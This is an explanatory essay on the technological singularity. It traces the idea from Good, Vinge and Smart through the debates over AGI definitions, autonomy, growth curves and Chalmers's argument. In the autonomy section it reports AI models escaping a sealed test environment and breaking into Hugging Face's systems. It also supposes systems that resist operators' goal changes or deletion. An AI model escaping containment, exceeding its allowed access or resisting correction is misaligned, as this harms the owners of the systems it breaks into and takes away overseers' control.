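# The claim that machine intelligence will soon exceed human intelligence and autonomy: the evidence and its reception among futurists

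## The claim and its origins

The technological singularity is a supposed future transition in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow or direct. Its proponents argue that people have long built tools to extend their minds, from writing to the computer, and that these tools now improve much faster than human beings, families, governments and customs. If this difference lasts, they argue, the tools will soon think better than their makers. At some point the tools will also decide for themselves what to do, and will repair, supply and redesign themselves without human instruction.

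Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed this claim over about fifty years, and they did not all have the same event in mind. Some focused on the pace of change and others on what happens once a machine can design a better machine, so evidence for one version of the claim may not support another.

### The first statements

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops being well defined, for example because its value grows without limit. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer, seems to have been the first to apply it to human history, though the evidence is secondhand. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, recalled their conversation in a memoir published after von Neumann's death, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed how technology and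 ways of living were changing ever faster, as if history were heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account does not mention intelligent machines.

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, brought machines into the discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument rests mainly on this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded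 that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together.

Good also replied to an objection that B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in August 1962. Bowden thought a machine of merely human intelligence was not worth building, because people already have an easier way to produce human brains. Good agreed that a machine capable only of ordinary thought would not repay its cost. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build that machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, in which case machines would not stop at the human level.

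Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its present name, the singularity. *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, reprints the main passage of a short piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole. He was partly describing a problem for science fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war to hold back progress if they wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead.

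The same dictionary entry quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge said he first used the term at a scientific panel in 1982. He also said that he and von Neumann both expected a future that people could not know in advance, but he understood von Neumann to attribute this to technological progress in general. Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than human beings.

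The fullest early statement is a paper that Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium ten years after the *Omni* piece. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which intelligence greater than human might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between computers and people so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
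- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only the first of these routes involves a machine thinking on its own. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He held that, whatever the route, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed.

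Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge replied that the kind of machine Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he was less definite about how long the transition would take. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the paper with comments he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman control arrives within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or perhaps more than a century.

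Vinge based his confidence in the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec traced the growth of computing power from machines that predated the microchip, extended the trend to an estimate of the brain's capacity, and predicted robots that would improve themselves and surpass their makers. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, widened the argument from computers to technology as a whole. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that successive technologies together produce continuing exponential progress, even though each one levels off. According to *Exploring the 'Singularity'*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it could create "a rupture in the very fabric of human history".

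The American futurist John Smart linked the pace of change with the independence of machines. He founded the website Singularity Watch in 1999. *John Smart*, his profile on the online magazine Edge, lists his subjects as accelerating change, the singularity and "computational autonomy". His biography on *Who We Are*, a page of the IETI project, which seeks contact with extraterrestrial intelligence, defines the last of these as machine and infrastructure learning that does not depend on people.

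*Understanding the Singularity* (Chou, 2003) contains notes on a talk that Smart gave to about thirty people in a Stanford dormitory in May 2003. Smart ranked the systems in which change happens, from the individual through the family and the nation to the whole species, and said that these had evolved slowly while science and technology were advancing rapidly. He divided history into progressively shorter ages: an industrial age of 180 years, an information age of 70, a "symbiotic" age of 30 in which people and machines work closely together, and an "autonomy age" of 10. He placed the singularity at about 2060.

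In the talk, autonomy meant that each new generation of technology would need less human support than the one before, because it would increasingly regulate, supply, repair and direct itself. Its inner workings would also become harder for people to understand. Smart saw the beginnings of this in software that already designed circuits in place of engineers, and in evolutionary computation, where a program tries millions of designs and keeps the best. He still holds that the process runs partly by itself. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, the nonprofit he leads, still writes on its website that humanity does not fully control accelerating change and has a responsibility to understand and guide it better.

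### Three meanings of "singularity"

The meaning of "singularity" began to change almost as soon as Vinge introduced the term. A 1989 story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction credits him with the idea but describes a time when technology changes so quickly that trying to keep up overwhelms people, with no mention of greater intelligence. In a 2011 *New Yorker* article, also quoted there, the singularity is the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as humankind, and the pace of change is no longer part of the definition. In the 2003 talk, Smart counted seven separate concepts that people had combined, among them the arrival of AI able to compete with human beings, a sudden break, and a future that nobody can know.

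Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence, found that discussions of the singularity were splitting into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, associates these with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively.

The accelerating change view holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so technology changes faster now than it did five hundred years ago, and it changed faster then than five thousand years ago. It also holds that human intuition is linear, so people expect about as much change in the years ahead as they have already lived through. A stronger form of the view adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict it fairly well.

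The event horizon view holds that once minds greater than human ones are shaping events, people can no longer predict what will happen. It takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, from behind which no light reaches an outside observer.

The intelligence explosion is I. J. Good's idea that an intelligent machine would build a more intelligent one, which would then do the same, so that each advance causes the next.

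Someone can hold one of these views and reject the other two. Suppose an engineer has charted the performance of computer chips for thirty years. She expects it to keep doubling at the same rate for another thirty, and she predicts the year when a cheap computer will do her job as well as she does. She believes in the strong form of accelerating change. She doesn't believe in an event horizon, because she trusts her forecasts for the years after that date as much as those for the years before it. She doesn't expect an intelligence explosion either, because in her experience each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and she thinks machine designers will be just clever enough to keep the doubling time constant.

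Good's argument requires only a first machine that designs machines better than people do. It does not depend on a historical trend, so a person could accept it while believing that technology in general has been slowing down for decades. The claim that machines will soon exceed human intelligence and act autonomously does not require the idea of an event horizon. Its timing usually rests on accelerating change, and its prediction of autonomy on the line of thought that runs from Good through Vinge to Smart.

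### Moore's law and three growth curves

Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Smart all relied on the growth of computing power. The best-known measure of that growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a microchip doubles roughly every two years. IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* adds that the cost of computers halves over the same period. At that pace, a chip has 32 times as many transistors after ten years and about a thousand times as many after twenty.

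At the end of the 2003 talk, Smart asked the audience what they would measure today to find out whether computing worldwide was on an "S-curve", which levels off, or a "J-curve", which keeps bending upward. J-curves come in two kinds with very different endings, so there are three curves to tell apart. In the formulas below, x(t) is the amount after t years and x₀ is the starting amount.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, d:

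x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage each year. Money at fixed compound interest grows this way, and so does the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law. The quantity is finite at every date, however steep the curve looks.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts in nearly the same way but has a limit, L:

x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

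In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls as a quantity approaches its limit. Absolute growth is fastest at half the limit and then slows. Living populations are the standard example. Smart argued that they level off because resources run short and similar species compete for the same niche. He believed computation was the only exception.

Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and its formula contains a final date, T:

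x(t) = x₀ · T / (T − t)

As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and the value grows without limit. This happens because the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity, so each time the quantity doubles, the next doubling takes half as long.

In an example comparing the three curves, each quantity starts at 1. The exponential curve has a doubling time d of 10 years, the logistic curve has the same d and a limit of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has a final date of year 20.

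| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.88 | no finite value |
| 50 | 32.00 | 24.43 | – |
| 100 | 1,024.00 | 91.18 | – |

For the first ten years the three curves never differ by more than about 6 percent, so slightly noisy measurements could fit any of the formulas. The hyperbolic curve then quickly outgrows the other two. Its first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, and all of its infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years. The other two stay close for much longer. At year 20 the logistic curve is only 3 percent below the exponential one, and its growth does not begin to slow in absolute terms until about year 66. By year 100 the exponential value is eleven times the logistic one.

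Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, and writers on the subject have not always distinguished it from the exponential. In 1993 Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but the process he described, in which each generation of minds creates the next more quickly, is closer to hyperbolic growth. Smart's series of ever-shorter ages follows a similar curve. Neither man's argument depended on a literal infinity, and Vinge (2005) told a conference that he had chosen the word "singularity" by analogy.

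In the same talk, Vinge described hardware improvement as a line lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. Each technology may follow an S-curve and level off, but the overall line can keep rising exponentially if engineers have a new technology ready each time.

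## What it means to exceed human intelligence and to be autonomous

Nobody can count intelligence or autonomy the way engineers count transistors on a chip. The claim that machines will soon have more of both than people do can be checked only after someone specifies which people, which abilities and what sort of independence it covers. Under some interpretations the claim came true decades ago, and under others it is still false. For a few, it is hard to think of an observation that would settle it.

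### Which people the machine has to beat

The most modest reading compares the machine with one ordinary person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) develops this reading in detail. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on more than a century of research into which test scores rise and fall together. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10 percent, and only a system that scores 100 percent qualifies as AGI. The definition excludes physical skill and the specialised know-how of particular jobs.

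This standard is higher than it sounds because full marks require mastery of all ten abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit describes a highly proficient person and not everyone with a degree. The total can also mislead. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on storing memories would score 90 percent but have a form of amnesia, so someone would have to brief it again every day. The leading systems of 2025 had this memory gap, and their users often worked around it by loading a whole project into working memory at the start of each session.

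Other researchers set a lower standard. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, published a commentary in *Nature* in 2026. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they weigh tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They found that the leading language models had already reached the expert tier. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published by Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist.

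These two groups disagree less about machines than about what "general intelligence" means. Hendrycks and colleagues would deny the term to a machine that lacks a single required ability, while Chen and his co-authors regard many features of human thinking as inessential to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also traces the negative verdict to the requirement that a machine match an educated adult across the full range of abilities, since the abilities of the systems tested in 2025 were uneven.

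A far more demanding reading compares the machine with the best expert in every field, which is the standard Good set for his ultraintelligent machine. No human comes close to meeting it, because the best chess player in the world is not also the best translator and the best tax lawyer. A machine would have to beat thousands of different champions, but it can do this one field at a time, and machines did so in chess long ago. Even the superhuman tier in the *Nature* commentary, which requires revolutionary discoveries, is lower than Good's standard, because a few people have made such discoveries.

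Both of these readings treat intelligence as something that one person has. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence is already a property of groups, so it is unclear what "human scale" means. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Language lets each generation build on knowledge that nobody could reconstruct alone, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinate people over periods longer than a lifetime.

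A machine might beat every living person at every test and still fall short of humanity as a whole, which has libraries, laboratories and markets, and billions of people working on different problems at once. But people use AI too. If humanity's abilities include everything people can do with AI, then no AI could ever exceed humanity, because people could adopt the machine's answer. A meaningful comparison has to be with people who have only the tools of some earlier date.

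It would also be unfair to compare one copy of a program with eight billion people. Evans and colleagues describe AI agents that split into copies, divide a task among themselves and combine the results. They expect any intelligence explosion to come from a mixed society of people and machines that grows the way a city does. If they are right, no single machine will ever exceed humanity, though a large population of machines might.

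### Two kinds of social intelligence

Someone who says that machines will exceed human "social intelligence" may mean collective intelligence, which is what people can work out together through language, institutions and tools. They may also mean interpersonal skill, the ability to understand, persuade and cooperate with other people. A research institute can have great collective intelligence even if its staff are tactless, and a confidence trickster who works alone can have great interpersonal skill.

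Hendrycks and colleagues spread interpersonal skill across several of their ten abilities instead of listing it separately. They count understanding how others feel as part of common sense, and reading facial expressions as part of vision. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes or wants, is one of five kinds of reasoning. Because the reasoning tests make up 10 percent of the total score, a system could fail every theory-of-mind question and still get 90 percent or more. The list includes no test of whether a system can persuade a sceptic or maintain a working relationship for a year.

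Machines have made more progress in interpersonal skill than the word "social" might suggest. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the idea that machines are catching up with people, but they grant that AI will outperform nearly all of us at explaining a diagnosis empathetically. They also insist that it has no needs and no stake in anything. Both claims can be true, because social skill doesn't require concern for others, as con artists show, and an observer can measure it without knowing what, if anything, the machine feels.

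Success at one kind of social intelligence, such as winning arguments, is poor evidence of success at the other, such as running a health service or replacing a scientific community. Evans and colleagues do see a link between group reasoning and single machines. They report that two step-by-step reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote out what looks like a debate among several points of view while working on hard problems. The researchers prompted and amplified this debate and, from the resulting changes in accuracy, attributed the models' advantage to it. In related experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers used this conversational style more without being asked to. These results are good evidence that argument helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence that one model contains a society, since the "participants" share the same training and blind spots.

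### Whether intelligence has a scale at all

Some critics think all of these comparisons rest on a mistake. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected to the picture of intelligence as a single line, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses further up and machines about to pass them. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and argued that nobody can, because animals have many types of thinking and no single measure covers them all. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though it is less capable in other ways. A pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that we should think of AI as a collection of different alien minds.

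Kelly also argued from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does a bit of everything will do none of it as well as a specialist. Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist, made a similar case from economics. A century ago, mental arithmetic was among the main signs of intelligence. Machines took over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, and each had its own period of very fast growth while intelligence in general had none. Szabo expected this pattern to continue because an economy built on extreme specialisation would always favour specialised machines over general ones.

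Riemer and Peter object to the word "surpass" because it assumes that human and machine intelligence are the same kind of thing. They write that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. People learn continuously through a living body, and their goals come from needs such as food, sleep and company. A language model has no such body or needs and does not learn continuously, although it has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It is far better than people at some tasks and does very badly at others that any child can do.

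Even people may not be general in the way the ladder suggests. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, use the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. An ordinary programmer can now write software that beats him easily. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest. Evolution made people good at what survival required, and people do not notice the tasks they cannot do.

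Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already answered this argument on social media. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic amounts people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, but it gives little reason to think machines won't overtake people. If humans are narrow specialists, a machine has fewer things to beat them at. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and propose to measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

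#### Measuring breadth instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, accept that nobody has found a stable definition of intelligence, and suggest doing without one. They would measure generality, meaning how well a system performs on average over a wide range of tasks. For a finite list of tasks, their definition comes to this:

G(M) = Σ q(t) · f(M, t)

Here f(M, t) is how well system M does task t, from 0 to 1, and q(t) is task t's share of the total. The formula does not require a single hidden quality called intelligence to produce all the results. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot only for handball and badminton, and it cannot play polo. Another tries to build in "athletic intelligence" and finds that the three games need incompatible designs. The third simply optimises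 the average over all three games and does best.

The weak point is q. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on two tasks and 0.1 on a third, while a person scores 0.6 on all three. If the tasks count equally, the machine wins by 0.63 to 0.60. If the third task counts for half the total and the others for a quarter each, the person wins by 0.60 to 0.50. Neither set of weights is more scientific than the other, so Kelly's objection also applies to the choice of weights.

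Dhar and colleagues recognize that two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also plot success against difficulty and calculate how widely a system's successes are spread, counting a narrower spread as more general. By their formula, a system that solves every problem up to difficulty 4 is only an eighth as general as one that solves every problem up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, because the stronger system's successes cover a wider range. This measure of generality is informative only alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

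#### Getting ahead without a common scale

A simpler reply to Kelly needs no weights. If the machine in the example improves until it scores 0.7 on the third task, it beats the person on every task, so it wins whatever the weights are. Reaching this verdict requires comparing the machine with the person on each task, but not deciding how much arithmetic matters relative to poetry. If the machine leads on most tasks but not all, the overall verdict still depends on the weights, but fewer choices of weights favour the person as the machine overtakes them on more tasks.

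Kelly partly concedes this. He writes that artificial minds will certainly exceed us in many dimensions, but that no one entity will do everything we do better. He draws a parallel with industrial machines, which after two hundred years can as a class outdo any human body, though no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Kelly is now making a prediction about machines, which could turn out to be false, and is no longer arguing that the comparison is meaningless.

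He and Szabo base the prediction on the claim that generalists lose to specialists. But that is a comparison between machines. A general AI could beat human beings in every field even if a specialised AI beat it in each one. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the system, although from the outside such a model looks like one generalist.

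#### What test scores have in common

Kelly also said that there is no single measure of general intelligence across minds. Psychologists have something close to one for humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single summary score, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the differences between test-takers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that this is a statistical pattern. It might reflect one underlying capacity, but it would also appear if different tests drew on overlapping skills.

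AI systems show the pattern more strongly than people do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of leading models that had all been tested on the same twelve benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. One summary score accounted for 79.4 percent of the differences in their results. Zhu also used models' results on the other benchmarks to predict how they would do on four benchmarks of paid professional work. Three summary scores predicted this slightly better than one, but one did better with a different family of statistical methods. Krakauer found that the share a single score accounted for peaked at 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 percent (based on only four models) after companies released models specialised in reasoning.

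These results count against the strongest form of Kelly's view, that ranking minds makes no sense at all. But they do not provide the scale that the singularity's proponents want. Zhu found that about half of the variation in the main score correlates with a model's release date, and newer models tend to be better at everything because their makers had more time, data and computing power. No humans took the tests, so the score ranks models only against each other, not against people or animals.

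### The parts of autonomy

A machine could surpass humans in all of these abilities and still do nothing until someone typed a question. Smart treated the autonomy of machines as separate from their intelligence. According to Chou's notes on his 2003 talk, Smart expected technology to become increasingly self-regulating, self-provisioning, self-repairing, self-directing and self-generating from about 2050. He expected this about ten years before AIs would claim to be self-aware, so he did not think machines had to be conscious before they could be autonomous.

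His five terms cover four abilities that do not always go together: acting without step-by-step instruction, choosing goals, keeping oneself running and improving oneself.

**Acting without step-by-step instruction** is the easiest form of autonomy. A thermostat can switch the heating on and off for years with nobody watching, so it is self-regulating in Smart's sense, yet it has next to no intelligence. An AI agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop to carry out a long task, differs in how many different situations it can handle between instructions. *Smart technologies*, an article on the philosophy of technology, similarly grades systems by how far they can respond to their environment without human intervention.

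**Choosing goals** is harder to define. A chess engine picks its own moves, and no human could suggest better ones, but it cannot decide to lose on purpose or to play a different game. Riemer and Peter say that AI agents have the same limitation. The goal is kept outside the model, and the surrounding software has to supply it again at every step.

An incident from July 2026 shows how much a system can do without choosing its final goals. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Riemer and Peter, the models were solving the test they had been given, using whatever security loopholes they could find. So the models pursued a goal set by people, using means that those people had failed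 to rule out. The fact that such a system does not choose its final goals may not matter to the owner of the computers it breaks into.

A practical test of a system's autonomy is whether someone else can change its goals. An operator can redirect today's AI agents by editing a line of text, but can't do that to a person or even to a wasp. A system that kept pursuing an aim after its operators had tried to replace that aim would pass the test, whatever was going on inside it. Another definition of autonomy requires goals that are truly one's own. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) draws this kind of line between true agency and the mere impression of it, and puts much of today's "agentic AI" in the second group. By that definition people might not qualify either, since they did not choose to need food or company.

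**Keeping oneself running** covers Smart's self-provisioning and self-repairing. A bacterium has hardly any intelligence but is excellent at this. It finds food, repairs damage and copies itself, and Kelly notes that its ancestors have reproduced without a break for three billion years. Even the most advanced AI system cannot sustain itself in this way and depends on people for its electricity, spare parts and premises. A chess engine has superhuman skill but no independence, so more intelligence does not automatically bring more autonomy.

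The human standard for autonomy also depends on whether it refers to one person or to humanity as a whole. Most people in a modern city could not feed themselves for a month without farmers and lorry drivers. Only humanity as a whole, or a fairly large group of people, supports itself. An AI that earned money and paid for its own servers might quite soon be as autonomous as one city-dweller with a bank account, but to match humanity, machines would also have to run the power stations, mines and chip factories.

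A system can **improve itself** by learning from its own experience, as people do, or by building a better successor. People debating the claim often conflate the two. Current AI models do not learn from their own experience. Riemer and Peter point out that the models that broke into Hugging Face were unchanged afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared working with today's AI to having a brilliant new recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job" (quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). This limitation doesn't affect Good's argument, which requires only that machines design better machines.

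In an essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, Smart writes that humanity has crossed the threshold of recursive self-improvement, citing OpenAI's confirmation in February 2026 that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped to debug its own training. Riemer and Peter accept that models now write code and produce training data for later systems, but they say that people still start and direct each round. Both sides describe the same facts and differ on whether "self-improvement" allows for human help. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude such help, reserving the term "recursive AI" for a system that carries out all AI research and development and produces markedly better AI without human input.

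A company is the most awkward case. It sets goals, replaces staff who leave, raises money and reorganises itself, and it can outlive all its founders. Evans and colleagues observe that corporations and states already act with a collective agency that no individual member can fully control. By most of Smart's criteria a company is autonomous, and it is often more intelligent than its employees. Although it does not depend on any particular person, it depends wholly on people and would stop if all its employees stopped working. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, wrote of "self-catalyzing, self-organizing technological change". That phrase fits technology in the same limited way, because technology as a whole can drive its own change while every machine in it relies on people.

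Either part of the claim can therefore come true without the other. Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence keep human beings inside the system, and any of them would produce the singularity he describes without an autonomous machine. A modest program that was worse at algebra than a teenager would still be autonomous in an important sense if it copied itself, paid its bills and resisted deletion.

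### Thresholds and how to recognise them

Hendrycks and colleagues define several of these milestones separately, because some could come before human-level AI and others after it. Each observation below would show that one milestone had been reached, but not whether the others had.

| Threshold | What would show that a machine had crossed it |
|---|---|
| A well-educated adult | One system gets full marks on all ten mental abilities, using questions it has not seen before |
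| The best expert in every field | One system beats the leading specialists in each field on problems that are new to both |
| Humanity working together | AI systems make discoveries across the sciences faster than all the world's researchers can without AI |
| The best human interpersonal skill | Over months of dealings with strangers, a system understands, persuades and cooperates better than the most skilled people do |
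| Choosing its own goals | A system adopts an aim that nobody gave it, and keeps to it when its operators try to substitute another |
| Keeping itself running | A system obtains its own power, money and repairs for years after people stop supporting it |
| Improving itself | A system carries out every stage of developing a markedly better successor, with no human input |

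## The argument, premise by premise

Good, Vinge and Smart each supplied part of the case that machines will soon outthink people and run themselves, but none of them wrote it out as a chain of premises. Taken together, their reasoning comes to this:

1. A machine can in principle do whatever a human mind does.
2. Machines improve far faster than human biology or human institutions.
3. This improvement will carry machines past the human level, and soon.
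4. Machines will then take over their own improvement and their own direction.
5. Nothing will stop this from happening.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 33 percent. Premise 4 also combines two claims, that machines will take over the work of improvement and that they will take over its direction. A machine that designs its own successor has taken over the work, but it may be following someone's orders. To take over the direction, it would also have to decide what the successor is for, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect that.

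### Chalmers's version

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers produced a more careful argument for a narrower conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

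He then argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. Those who could build a smarter system may not want to, or someone may prevent them by law, by withholding funds or by force. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to prevent a singularity.

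The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized the argument after hearing Chalmers present it in a talk. Writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he complained that Chalmers refused to define his three levels, and he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. The published paper does contain definitions, and it uses "defeater" more narrowly. If human-level AI proves too hard for anyone to build, that difficulty doesn't count as a defeater, and Chalmers's first premise is false.

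His conclusion is still much weaker than the one drawn from the five premises. It leaves open whether defeaters will occur, whereas premise 5 is that they won't, and it doesn't mention autonomy. It also doesn't rely on any trend in computing, so evidence against Moore's law doesn't weaken it.

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. This step is easier to accept now than in 2010, when nobody knew which method would succeed, because the leading systems of 2026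 all come from machine learning.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on a "proportionality thesis" that a more intelligent designer can design proportionately more intelligent machines. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, so a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the explosion, and critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad have since pursued this objection.

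Even with no diminishing returns, 49 generations at two years each would take 98 years, so the explosion would be sudden only if the machines also thought faster. If each generation works twice as fast as its designer, progress follows the hyperbolic curve. The first generation takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers credits this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to Yudkowsky, and accepts that physical limits would cut the series short. The argument also assumes that designers spend their time thinking, not waiting for a factory to make the chips.

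Chalmers's argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, an idea that Kelly and others reject. In its place he uses any ability that helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. If programming ability explodes, other abilities will explode only to the extent that they correlate with it or with the ability to build systems that have them. In November 2026 an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. An explosion confined to mathematics and code would still be very important, but it would not give machines the whole range of human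 abilities.

### Whether machines can do what minds do

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that interact according to physical laws, and that a close enough simulation of those parts would behave much as the brain does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

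The argument from evolution is weaker. Bostrom and Carl Shulman objected that only an intelligent species can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve, so people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved even if it had evolved almost nowhere else. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, which suggests it is not so rare, but he agreed to give the argument from evolution a secondary role.

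#### Searle and the Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program could never amount to understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing he lacks.

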